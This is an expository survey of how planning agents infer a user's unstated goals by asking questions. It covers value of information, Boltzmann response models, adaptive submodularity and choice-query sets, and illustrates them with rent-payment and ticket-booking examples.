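# Learning human goal specifications through queries in planning

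## Planning for a goal that has been only partly stated

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a course of action that reaches a goal. In the textbook version, a person writes the goal down and the program searches for the most efficient way to reach it. The program ignores anything the person left out. This is often a mistake, because people seldom list everything they care about. Researchers have therefore studied agents that treat the goal itself as uncertain and ask the person about it.

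Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, describe a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects the payment to go out at the end of the month on a credit card. The chatbot picks an optimal plan for the request and pays immediately from the checking account, emptying it. The customer then incurs overdraft fees and has no money left to pay them. The plan still satisfies the request as worded, because the landlord received the rent.

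The user is the person who gives the agent a task and answers its questions. The stated goal is the set of conditions the user gave the agent (the rent gets paid). The true goal is everything the user wants the outcome to satisfy, stated or not (the rent gets paid and the money stays in the checking account).

Users leave out parts of their goals because they lack time, patience or foresight, or because they wrongly believe the agent has common sense (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*). They also don't ask for what they think is unavoidable. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who wants a route to an art museum and doesn't know the city has a metro. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the center, and may well want to, but wouldn't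 think to say so. An agent that knows about the metro may choose it instead.

### Goals, rewards and policies

A classical planning problem describes the world with fluents, which are facts that are either true or false. The rent example uses four: *rent paid*, *paid by card*, *money in checking* and *card on file*. A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment, so four fluents allow sixteen states. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some fluents true and others false. Paying from checking requires *money in checking*, and makes *rent paid* true and *money in checking* false. Scheduling a card payment requires *card on file*, and makes both *rent paid* and *paid by card* true (counting a scheduled payment as paid). The goal is a set of fluents that must be true at the end, and a plan is a sequence of actions that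 leads from the initial state to a state in which they are all true.

The stated goal puts no condition on the fluents outside it. If it is *rent paid* alone, both payment methods give a one-action plan, and the goal gives no basis for choosing between them. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) define a stated goal as misaligned with the true goal if some sequence of actions, carried out in the world as the agent models it, achieves the stated goal but not the true one. One such sequence is enough, so the goal is misaligned even if the planner happens to choose the card.

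In classical planning, every action has a certain outcome, whereas a Markov decision process (MDP) allows outcomes to be uncertain. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards, usually with a starting state and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the card payment goes through with probability 0.9, and that if the bank declines it, the agent can only pay from checking. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, such as +1 for every period in which the rent is up to date and −50 for emptying the checking account. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, such as "try the card, and if the bank declines it, pay from checking". The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average.

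A reward function can express trade-offs that a list of conditions can't, but it is hard to write down. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons. People struggle to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences, the function needs a number for every state and action, and people confuse how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a step toward other states. Regan and Boutilier therefore ask people for less information about the rewards, since a rough idea of them is often enough to find a near-optimal policy.

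Many of the algorithms in this field work with a policy's occupancy measure instead of with the policy directly. The occupancy measure, written x(s, a), is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Not every table of numbers can be an occupancy measure, because the agent can only leave a state as often as it arrives there. The flow constraint says so for every state s′:

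$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \delta(s',s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,T(s' \mid s,a)$$

Here T is the transition probability, and δ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other. With γ = 0.9 and the card-first policy, the agent tries the card once, at the start, so that entry is 1. It reaches the "declined" state one step later with probability 0.1, so the entry for paying from checking there is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and the remaining 8.91 belongs to the periods after payment, when the agent has nothing to do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe the same quantity as a frequency between 0 and 1, but their constraint gives the same total, so it is safer to read the quantity as a count.

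The value of a policy is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, where r is the reward. Finding the best policy then becomes a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves well, and the policy comes back out of the answer by dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state. For an agent that doesn't know the reward function there is a further convenience. The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the world, not on the rewards, so the agent can compute it once and score it against any reward function the user might have. With the numbers above:

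| Policy | Value if the user doesn't mind an empty account | Value if the user does mind (−50) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay from checking at once | 9.00 | −41.00 |
| Try the card first | 8.91 | 4.41 |

### From candidate goals to a plan

The methods in this field differ a great deal in detail, but nearly all of them run some version of the same loop:

1. Hold a set of candidate goals, meaning the goals or reward functions that the agent still considers possible.
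2. Choose a query, a question to the user about the goal.
3. Read the answer, using an assumption about how users with different true goals would reply (the response model).
4. Update the candidates.
5. Make a plan if the remaining candidates allow a good enough one, and otherwise ask again.

The candidates can take several forms. Mechergui and Sreedharan's 2023 method starts from a plan that the user thinks would work, and treats every fluent the user expects to be true at the end as a possible part of the true goal. Regan and Boutilier consider all the reward functions between known upper and lower limits, an infinite set that a few linear inequalities can describe. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, use a finite list of reward functions and a belief that assigns each one a probability.

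An agent without a belief removes the candidate goals that contradict the user's answer. An agent with a belief applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that a user with that goal would have given this answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the chatbot thinks there is a 50% chance that the customer minds an empty account, and assumes that customers answer such questions correctly nine times in ten. The reply "yes, I mind" raises that chance to 90%. If the chatbot assumed that customers never err, the reply would raise it to 100%.

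When the agent should stop asking questions depends on its aim. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, look for the fewest questions needed to find a safe policy or prove that none exists. Tulli and colleagues stop once the agent can achieve all the remaining candidates together, or once it finds that it can't achieve the ones the user has confirmed. Neither rule requires the agent to know the true goal when it stops. In the 2017 paper, Zhang and colleagues allow only one question because the user may have no time for more, so the agent must choose it well. The next section covers how to value a question.

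### Kinds of query

The simplest query is a yes-or-no question about one condition, such as "Does the rent have to go on the card?" Mechergui and Sreedharan argue for this form over a general question such as "Is that all you want?", which they expect to fail. In their example, a user who asks a household robot for tea would never think to specify that it should contain water, but can answer at once when the robot asks whether water matters. Tulli and colleagues also rely on users being able to recognize requirements they would not recall unprompted.

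A permission query asks whether the agent may change something. In Zhang and colleagues' work on side effects, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Other routes involve moving boxes that may hold fragile things, or opening a door. The robot treats everything it hasn't asked about as forbidden, so a question can only widen its options. Once the user allows the door, the robot has a safe route and could stop asking. But that route is the slowest of the safe ones, and asking about the boxes might reveal a faster one.

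Other queries are about how much things matter. The agent can offer a choice between plans ("today from checking, or on the 30th by card?"), and the answer gives information about every respect in which the plans differ. Complete policies are usually too large for a person to compare, so the options tend to be short sequences of states and actions, called trajectories. Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which ask whether the reward for some action in some state is at least a given number. A bank customer might find such a question strange, but they point out that the agent can rephrase it as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, a standard method in decision analysis. They also note that answering yes or no is easier than giving the number itself.

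Language models have made free-text questions practical. Sikes and Sreedharan use one model to write questions about the user's goal and a second model, standing in for the user, to answer them. The other kinds of query have a fixed set of possible answers, so the agent can work out beforehand how each answer would affect its candidates. With free text, the agent has to interpret the reply before it can update its candidates, and a misreading carries through to the plan.

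### Planning before the goal is certain

The agent usually has some doubt about the goal however many questions it asks, and it still has to act. It can choose the policy with the highest average value over its belief, which is also the optimal policy for the average of the candidate reward functions. It can choose the policy whose worst shortfall from the best available is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. Or it can look for a plan that satisfies every remaining candidate goal.

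In the rent example, the first two rules nearly always agree. Trying the card first loses at most 0.09 against the alternative, while paying from checking can lose more than 45. Paying from checking has the higher average only if the agent assigns a probability of less than about 0.2% to the customer minding. Below that probability the rules disagree, because minimax regret does not account for how unlikely the bad case is.

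If one plan satisfies every candidate goal, the planner may not need to find out which goal is the true one. In the version without declined cards, for example, the true goal might be any combination of *rent paid*, *paid by card* and *money in checking* that includes *rent paid*. If there was money in checking to begin with, a card payment leaves all three true, so the chatbot can pay without asking any questions and will never learn which combination the customer had in mind.

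Mechergui and Sreedharan tested their 2023 algorithm on 25 problems from planning competitions. They kept each original goal as the true goal, deleted one condition at random to produce the stated goal, and deleted parts of the action descriptions to simulate a user with mistaken beliefs about the agent. In 13 of the 25 problems, the algorithm asked no questions. One of these had 69 conditions that a naive agent would have asked about one by one. But in Blocksworld, where the agent rearranges stacks of blocks, the algorithm needed between 2.6 and 7.3 questions on average, out of a possible 3 to 8. It is hard to say how well these figures apply to people, since random deletion only crudely imitates the way they forget and misunderstand.

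The guarantee also depends on which conditions are listed as candidates. A plan that makes every listed condition true can still cause an unlisted harm, so the agent needs extra fluents for harms to avoid, such as *no overdraft fee*. The plan may also include unnecessary steps to satisfy conditions the user never cared about.

### Asking compared with watching

An older way to find out what someone wants is to watch what they do. If the chatbot had seen the customer charge the rent to a card on the 30th of every month, it might not have needed to ask. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, infer goals from actions with ordinary planning software. For each possible goal, they compare the cost of reaching it in a way that fits the observed actions with the cost of reaching it in a way that doesn't. A goal becomes less probable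 if the observed actions would be a detour on the way to it.

However, people take detours, and their plans sometimes fail. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, object that much earlier work assumes people act optimally, or nearly so, and requires the observer to solve the whole problem in advance for every possible goal. They model a person who plans a limited way ahead, acts, and then plans again. The observer begins with a prior probability for each goal and revises it after each action. In one of their puzzles, the person wants a blue gem behind locked doors but wastes a key, which puts the gem permanently out of reach. Their method still infers that the blue gem was the goal.

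Even with a good model of the actor, several explanations can fit what the actor does. In *Sequential Plan Recognition*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues narrow these down by asking the actor whether a candidate plan matches the one they intend. In active goal recognition, which falls between watching and asking, the observer acts to get better evidence. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) covers the case where the observer sees only part of what is going on.

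Asking questions gives the agent control over the evidence it gets. A person demonstrating a task doesn't know which parts the agent is unsure about, as Zhang and colleagues (2017) note, and so can't aim the demonstration at them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close it passes to a person. The robot may learn the wrong lesson about distance, and a second demonstration from the same teacher may be no better. The robot can instead ask the teacher to choose between two trajectories that differ in how close they pass to the person.

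Answering questions takes the user's time and effort. Biyik, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, treat both as inherent to asking a question, and cite earlier findings that robots which ask difficult questions can frustrate people. It is not clear that answering questions is less work overall than demonstrating. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from 12 people who answered questions with ratings from a separate group of 12 who corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was far lower for questions (3.8) than for corrections (31.7). Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for corrections, a difference that could be chance in groups this small. Without the physical component, the scores were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7. The study therefore gives no good evidence that answering questions was mentally easier.

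## How much a question is worth

An agent that can ask only a few questions has to compare them before it asks any. It can compare them by how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about the goal (information gain), or by how much the answer would improve its plan (expected value of information, or EVOI). The two measures can rank the same questions differently.

The idea of choosing questions by their effect on the plan comes from work on medical decisions. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, wanted to advise pregnant women on prenatal tests, which can detect Down syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage. The best choice depends on how a woman feels about 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about. Their program started from a probability distribution over preferences, estimated from other women's answers. At each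 step it asked the question with the highest value of information, a measure decision analysts had used since the 1960s. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, extended this approach to allow for mistaken answers, include a penalty for each question, and plan over a whole series of questions.

### Updating the belief

To value a question, the agent has to work out what it would believe after each possible answer. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of candidate goal g after answer a to query q:

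$$P(g \mid a, q) = \frac{P(a \mid q, g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid q, g')\,P(g')}$$

Here P(g) is the probability before the answer, and P(a | q, g) comes from the response model.

The simplest response model assumes that users always answer correctly. The update then removes the candidate goals that contradict the answer and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Zhang and colleagues, for example, offer a user several plans and assume the user picks the one with the highest value under the true goal. This assumption keeps the calculations simple, but a single mistaken answer permanently removes the true goal, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

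The most common alternative is the Boltzmann model, in which mistakes are more likely when the options are close in value. If option i has value V_i(g) to a user with goal g, the user chooses it with probability

$$P(i \mid q, g) = \frac{e^{\beta V_i(g)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta V_j(g)}}$$

The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and as β grows the chance of a mistake approaches zero. With β = 1 and two plans, the user picks the better one 73% of the time if it is better by 1 point and 95% of the time if it is better by 3. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the exponential form by showing that it adds the fewest assumptions when the agent knows only that the person does well enough on average. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), this distribution is still the standard model in reinforcement learning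 from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of their outputs.

The right value of β is less clear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the usual formula omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1, and that a person's choices alone can't determine it. Doubling all the values and halving β gives the same probabilities, so to estimate β the agent also needs some choices for which it already knows the values. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), setting β too high is especially harmful.

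For a yes-or-no question, a fixed error rate is often simpler. Boutilier uses one probability for a mistaken yes and another for a mistaken no, and sets both to 3% in the experiments.

### Information gain and EVOI

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief, in bits:

$$H(P) = -\sum_g P(g)\,\log_2 P(g)$$

It is 0 when the agent is certain of the goal and log₂ n when n goals are equally likely. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy:

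$$IG(q) = H(P) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H(P_a)$$

P(a | q) is the overall probability of answer a, averaged over the candidates, and P_a is the belief after that answer.

Another way to calculate the same number is to take the agent's uncertainty about what the user will answer and subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the user's goal. *Asking Easy Questions* uses this to explain why choosing by information gain also tends to produce questions that people find easy. A question scores well if the agent can't predict the answer but the user can give it with confidence. A choice between two identical plans scores zero, because the user would have to guess.

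EVOI requires the value of the best plan under a belief. That plan is also the best plan for the mean reward, as rearranging the average value of a policy shows:

$$\sum_g P(g) \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r_g(s,a) \;=\; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) \Big[\sum_g P(g)\,r_g(s,a)\Big]$$

The left side is the value of a policy with occupancy measure x, averaged over the candidate goals. The bracket on the right is the mean reward. The two sides are equal because x doesn't depend on the rewards. The agent therefore only has to solve one ordinary planning problem.

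This works only if the agent learns nothing more about the goal while it acts, since otherwise its behavior, and therefore x, would depend on which goal is true. The candidates' rewards must also be on a common scale, as Boutilier mentions in a footnote. If one candidate had its rewards in cents and the others in dollars, it would count a hundred times too much.

The expected posterior utility (EPU) of a question is the value the agent can expect if it hears the answer and then picks the best plan. EVOI is the improvement over picking a plan without asking:

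$$EPU(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,\max_\pi V(\pi; P_a)$$

$$EVOI(q) = EPU(q) - \max_\pi V(\pi; P)$$

V(π; P) is the average value of policy π under belief P. The expected value of information (EVOI) is never negative if the response model is right, because the agent can always keep its original plan. EVOI takes more computation than information gain because the agent must solve a planning problem for each possible answer to each question.

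### An example with four goals

Suppose a travel program is about to buy a ticket, and four goals are equally likely. A cheap, nonrefundable ticket is worth 10 under goals 2, 3 and 4, but −30 under goal 1, which includes being able to cancel. A refundable ticket is worth 2 under every goal. If the program doesn't ask a question, the nonrefundable ticket has an expected value of (−30 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 0, so the program buys the refundable one, which has an expected value of 2.

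| Question | Information gain | Plan after the answer | EPU | EVOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Goals 1–2 or goals 3–4?" | 1 bit | Safe after "1–2", bold after "3–4" | ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6 | 4 |
| "Goal 1 or not?" | 0.81 bits | Safe after "goal 1", bold after "not" | ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 10 = 8 | 6 |
| "Do you like trains?" (there is no train) | 1 bit | Safe after either answer | 2 | 0 |

The question that splits the goals evenly gives more information, but asking about goal 1 is worth more. The choice of plan depends only on the probability of goal 1, and the bold plan of buying the cheap ticket is better whenever that probability is below 0.2. After the answer "goals 1–2", the probability is 0.5, so the program buys the refundable ticket, although half the time the true goal is goal 2 and the cheap ticket would have been better.

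Suppose each of the four goals comes in two equally likely versions, one for users who like trains and one for users who don't. There are now eight candidates and 3 bits of uncertainty. Asking whether the user likes trains removes one bit, but the program can't book a train, so it buys the same ticket whatever the answer.

If the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the question about goal 1 remains worth more than the even split (4.6 against 3), though the even split still gives more information (0.53 bits against 0.41). If the user is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the question about goal 1 is worth nothing, because even after the answer "not goal 1", goal 1 would be too likely for the program to risk the cheap ticket.

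EVOI is the better measure if the agent has only one task and knows its options. But it doesn't count the value an answer might have later. If the program will book more trips for the same person, some of them by rail, the answer about trains could still be useful.

### Asking several questions

A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information. Identifying one of n equally likely goals therefore takes at least log₂ n such answers on average, which is 2 for four goals and about 10 for a thousand. The agent can reach or come very close to this minimum if it always has a question that splits the remaining candidates in half, but often it won't have one. If it can only ask questions like "Is it goal 7?", finding the right goal among a thousand takes about 500 questions on average.

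Finding the best order of questions is known in computer science as the optimal decision tree problem. It is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds the best order. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) reviews the methods that come close. Most are greedy, meaning they pick the question that looks best now, get the answer, and repeat. Generalized binary search picks the question expected to rule out the most probability. If the questions are yes-or-no, take equal effort, and always get correct answers, this is the question that splits the probability most evenly, which is also the one information gain would pick.

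Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified a condition under which greedy choice is provably close to the best. Let Δ(q | ψ) be the expected benefit of asking q after the agent has heard the answers ψ. The benefit is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(q \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(q \mid \psi')$$

whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and perhaps some more. In other words, a question never becomes more useful because of what the agent has already heard. If this holds, and no question has a negative expected benefit, then k greedy questions achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected benefit of the best possible strategy with k questions. Golovin and Krause proved that the probability ruled out by correct answers satisfies the condition when the goals are equally likely, and that a small adjustment extends this to unequal probabilities.

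The number of questions that greedy choice needs to reach a required total benefit, Q, proved harder to bound. Golovin and Krause first claimed that its cost is at most 1 + ln Q times the lowest possible. Other researchers found a flaw in the proof, and a revised bound squared the factor. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) then disproved the revised bound. In its example, two tests cover separate ground and a third overlaps with both. All three look equally good at the start, so a greedy method may begin with the overlapping one, and it then needs the other two anyway. The revised bound implies that greedy choice is optimal here, but its cost was 15% higher than the best strategy's. In a larger example it was 30% higher.

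Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, had by then proved a weaker bound. For n equally likely goals, the cost of greedy choice is at most 4(1 + ln(n − 1)) times the minimum. For a thousand goals the factor is about 32, so the bound would allow 300 questions where 10 are enough. Greedy choice does much better in practice, and it performed very well on the real-world data that Al-Thani and colleagues tried. Szyfelbein's new algorithm picks questions in groups that together split the candidates into small sets. Its bound on the average cost is looser, at 7.3 log₂ n times the minimum, but it also limits the worst-case cost to 3.65 log₂ n times the minimum.

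All these results are about identifying the exact goal, which the agent may not need to do. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives an example with n equally likely candidates, where all that matters is whether the last one is true. Each question asks about one candidate, so asking about the last one would be enough. But generalized binary search scores all the questions equally, and it may ask n/2 of them on average before reaching that one.

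Their solution is to group the candidates that call for the same decision and draw a link between every two candidates in different groups. An answer cuts a link when it rules out the candidate at either end. The agent asks the question expected to cut the most links, with each link weighted by the product of its two candidates' probabilities. In the travel example, goal 1 is one group and goals 2, 3 and 4 are the other, so there are three links. "Goal 1 or not?" cuts all three whatever the answer, and the even split cuts 2.5 on average. This measure is adaptive submodular, but the performance bound that Golovin and colleagues published for it relied on the flawed proof. The measure also does not account for how harmful a wrong decision would be.

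Choosing by EVOI one question at a time can also fail by giving the agent no reason to ask anything. Boutilier's example has six outcomes arranged in a ring, plus a safe one. The user values two neighboring outcomes in the ring at 0.9 to 1 and the other four at 0 to 0.1, but the agent doesn't know which two. It can choose a 50/50 gamble between any two neighbors, or take the safe outcome, which is worth about 0.75. A question about one outcome always leaves at least two pairs possible, and even with two pairs left, the best gamble is worth only 0.725, so the agent would still take the safe outcome. Every question therefore has an EVOI of zero, although two or three questions in a row would identify the pair and raise the expected value to 0.95.

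The questions in this example are worth more together than separately, which adaptive submodularity rules out. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) shows that when answers can be mistaken, choosing questions greedily can still do arbitrarily badly if the questions complement each other in this way.

### The cost of asking and when to stop

Boutilier gives each question a cost, c(q), which can include computation and the user's time and mental effort. The simplest rule is to ask the question with the largest EVOI(q) − c(q), and to stop when no question has an EVOI above its cost. If a question costs 5 in the travel example, "Goal 1 or not?" is still worth asking, with a net gain of 1, but the even split is not.

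EVOI is on the same scale as the value of the plan, so the agent only has to express the cost of a question on that scale. With information gain, the agent must decide how much effort a bit is worth. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) subtracts a cost from the information gain and uses the difference to decide when to stop asking. In simulations, this rule came close to the highest achievable total of information gain minus cost. Because that total uses the same measure as the rule, the result doesn't show whether people would think the questions stopped at the right time.

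Chajewska and colleagues instead stop asking questions when the expected loss falls below a threshold. The expected loss is the average difference in value between the best plan for the user's actual preferences and the plan the agent would choose now. In the travel example it starts at 6, because the refundable ticket is 8 points worse than the cheap one under three of the four goals.

They tested the method on preferences that researchers had recorded from 51 pregnant women in an earlier study. They estimated the starting distribution from four fifths of the women and used the recorded preferences of the rest to answer the program's questions. Depending on the mother's age, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a loose threshold and 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 with the loose threshold and at most 0.015 with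 the stricter one, but the largest single loss with the loose threshold was 0.28. The program usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it was more likely to ask too many questions than too few. Real interviews would probably go less smoothly, because people can get tired or misunderstand a question.

The expected loss can also be used to check the simple rule. It equals what the agent would gain by learning the true goal outright, so no series of questions can be worth more. If the expected loss is lower than the cost of every question, the agent should stop. If some question has an EVOI above its cost, the agent should ask it. If neither is true, looking one question ahead isn't enough to decide whether to ask. In Boutilier's ring example, each question costs 0.02, the best EVOI is 0 and the expected loss is 0.2. The agent would stop under the simple rule, but asking two or three questions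 would be well worth the cost.

Boutilier's answer is to treat the whole conversation as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is an MDP whose state the agent can't see directly. Here the hidden state is the user's preferences. The agent can ask a question, which changes only its belief, or carry out a plan, which ends the process. The value of a belief is then

$$V^*(P) = \max\Big\{\max_\pi V(\pi; P),\;\; \max_q \Big[-c(q) + \gamma \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,V^*(P_a)\Big]\Big\}$$

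The agent acts if the first term is larger and asks if the second is. Because V* appears again on the right, the value of a question includes the value of the later questions it makes worthwhile.

This equation is very hard to solve, since preferences can vary continuously and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Boutilier solved it approximately. A problem with only four outcomes and six decisions took over three hours on a PC of the time, though the program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was also so rough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked questions that made no sense. The agent could instead compute EVOI a few questions ahead, which would be enough for the ring example, but it would have to do this while the user waits.

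## Asking people to choose between plans

An agent that can compute the EVOI of a question still needs a list of questions to compute it for. It could ask about single conditions, numbers, trade-offs or complete plans, so the list could grow indefinitely. But an agent that will ask one question and then act loses nothing by considering only questions of the form "Which of these plans do you prefer?"

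### Why plans are enough

In *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) proved this for any fixed number of answers, k. Their proof also gives a way to improve a question with k possible answers. The agent works out which plan it would adopt after each answer, then asks the user to choose among those k plans instead.

In the travel example, "Goals 1–2 or goals 3–4?" has an EPU of only 6, because users who have goal 2 end up with the refundable ticket. If the program asks "Refundable or nonrefundable?" instead, those users pick the nonrefundable ticket and the EPU rises to 8. Whatever the original question, a user who chooses directly between the plans it could lead to can always take the one their answer would have led to, and may find a better one.

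The proof assumes that users pick the best of the k plans without error. This may be optimistic if the plans are long. A traveler might know at once whether they may need to cancel, but still pick the worse of two complete itineraries.

The result also fails if the agent can ask more than one question. Suppose there are four plans and the user might rank them in any order. Two questions that each offer two plans can rule out only two of the four, so the agent may still not know which plan is best. It would do better to ask "Is the best plan one of A and B, or one of C and D?" and then offer the two plans in the chosen pair. Cohn and colleagues prove that the agent needs only questions about groups of plans, however many questions it can ask. A series of n questions with k answers each can end in kⁿ ways, so the agent can look for the best set of kⁿ plans and then divide it into groups. With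 three yes-or-no questions, though, the user would have to start by comparing two groups of four plans. Cohn and colleagues expect people to find this hard unless the groups match familiar categories, such as going by train or by plane.

### Good recommendations are good questions

The agent still has to find the best k plans to offer. Computing the EPU of a set is slow, because after each answer the agent searches all its plans again for the best one. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found an easier quantity to maximize. They consider a shop that shows a customer k products and lets the customer take one. If customers choose correctly, the value of showing set S is its expected utility of selection (EUS):

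$$EUS(S) = \sum_g P(g)\,\max_{\pi \in S} V_g(\pi)$$

The EPU of a set is at least as high as its EUS, because an agent that hears the user's choice can still switch to a better plan from outside the set. But the agent could have offered those better plans in the first place. If it replaces each option with the plan it would adopt after the user chose that option, the new set's EUS is at least the old set's EPU. The set with the highest EUS therefore also has the highest EPU, so the shop doesn't have to choose between showing attractive products and learning about the customer.

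The k options with the highest expected values usually don't make the best set. Suppose the travel program finds a second refundable ticket, worth 1.9 under every goal. The two refundable tickets have the highest expected values (2 and 1.9, against 0 for the nonrefundable one), but offering both is worth only 2, while offering one of each kind is worth 8.

Query iteration repeats the replacement step until the set stops changing. It is fast, but it can stop at a set that isn't the best. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011), finding the best set from a catalog of 506 products took two weeks by computing EPU exactly and two days by computing EUS exactly. A greedy method took 0.93 seconds, and query iteration took 0.05 seconds.

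The equivalence holds fairly well when users make mistakes. It remains exact if users choose each wrong option with the same small probability, though the best set may then have fewer than k different options. Under the Boltzmann model, the best recommendation set is close to the best question. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) also proves a version for agents that use minimax regret.

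### Building the set without listing every policy

Even the greedy method checks every option each time it adds one to the set. That is practical for 506 products but not for policies, because an MDP with only 20 states and 3 actions has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, policies that always take the same action in the same state. Zhang and colleagues (2017) build the set greedily without listing the policies.

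The agent starts with the policy it would follow without asking, which is the best one for the mean reward. It then looks for the policy that would add most to the EUS. Let B_g be the value, under goal g, of the best policy already in the set. A new policy π only helps users with goal g if it beats B_g, so the agent maximizes the average margin:

$$\sum_g P(g)\,\max\big(V_g(\pi) - B_g,\; 0\big)$$

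It repeats this step until the set has k policies.

In the travel example, the refundable ticket comes first. The nonrefundable ticket beats it by 8 points under three of the four goals. Under goal 1 the nonrefundable ticket is 32 points worse, but the margin counts as 0 because a user with that goal would choose the refundable one. The average margin is 6, which is the EVOI of offering the two tickets.

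The maximum in the formula means that an ordinary linear program can't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues introduce two new variables for each goal: y_g, the margin that the program counts, and z_g, a switch that is either 0 or 1. The agent then solves

$$\max_{x,\,y,\,z}\; \sum_g P(g)\,y_g$$

subject to

$$y_g \le \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r_g(s,a) - B_g + M(1 - z_g), \qquad y_g \le M z_g$$

where M is a very large number and x must satisfy the flow constraint for occupancy measures. With the switch at 1, the second limit is too loose to matter and y_g can be at most the true margin. With the switch at 0, y_g can be at most zero. The solver therefore turns the switch on for the goals where the new policy is an improvement. Because x can be the occupancy measure of any policy, the program covers them all without listing them.

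This is a mixed integer linear program, which standard software can solve, and the agent must solve one for each policy in the set. Solving time can still grow very quickly with the number of candidate goals, because each goal adds a switch. The new policy is always the best one for the mean reward of the goals that are switched on (goals 2, 3 and 4 in the travel example). Zhang and colleagues show that each policy in the best possible set is also the best one for the mean reward of some group of goals.

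The greedy set's EUS is at least

$$1 - \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^k$$

times the highest possible. That is 0.75 for two options and 0.70 for three, and it falls toward 0.63 as k grows. The guarantee applies to the total value of the plan and not to the improvement from asking. If the agent's original plan is worth 80 and the best question would raise this to 100, the formula guarantees only 75, which the agent already exceeds without asking anything.

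Zhang and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. A simulated robot crossed a 5 × 30 grid and collected rocks on the way. Each candidate reward function gave positive rewards for one group of rocks and −1 for all the others. With two options, the greedy set's EVOI was close to the best set's, and the greedy set took much less time to find. It also always beat the best of 10 randomly generated sets. It beat the best of 50 when one candidate's rocks were worth 5 points and the other candidates' rocks were worth 1, since few random sets included a policy for collecting the valuable rocks.

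### Turning policies into short trajectories

Since complete policies are too large for people to compare, Zhang and colleagues use the best policy question they can find as a target, and look for an easier question that would reveal nearly the same thing. If q* is the policy question and Q is the set of questions the agent is able to ask, it asks

$$q = \arg\min_{q \in Q} H(q^* \mid q)$$

The conditional entropy H(q* | q) measures how unsure the agent would still be, after hearing the answer to q, about which policy the user would have picked. Substituting q for the policy question is called query projection. If the policy question is whether to avoid other cars or hit them, two short clips that start behind another car would be a good substitute, but two clips of an empty road would not.

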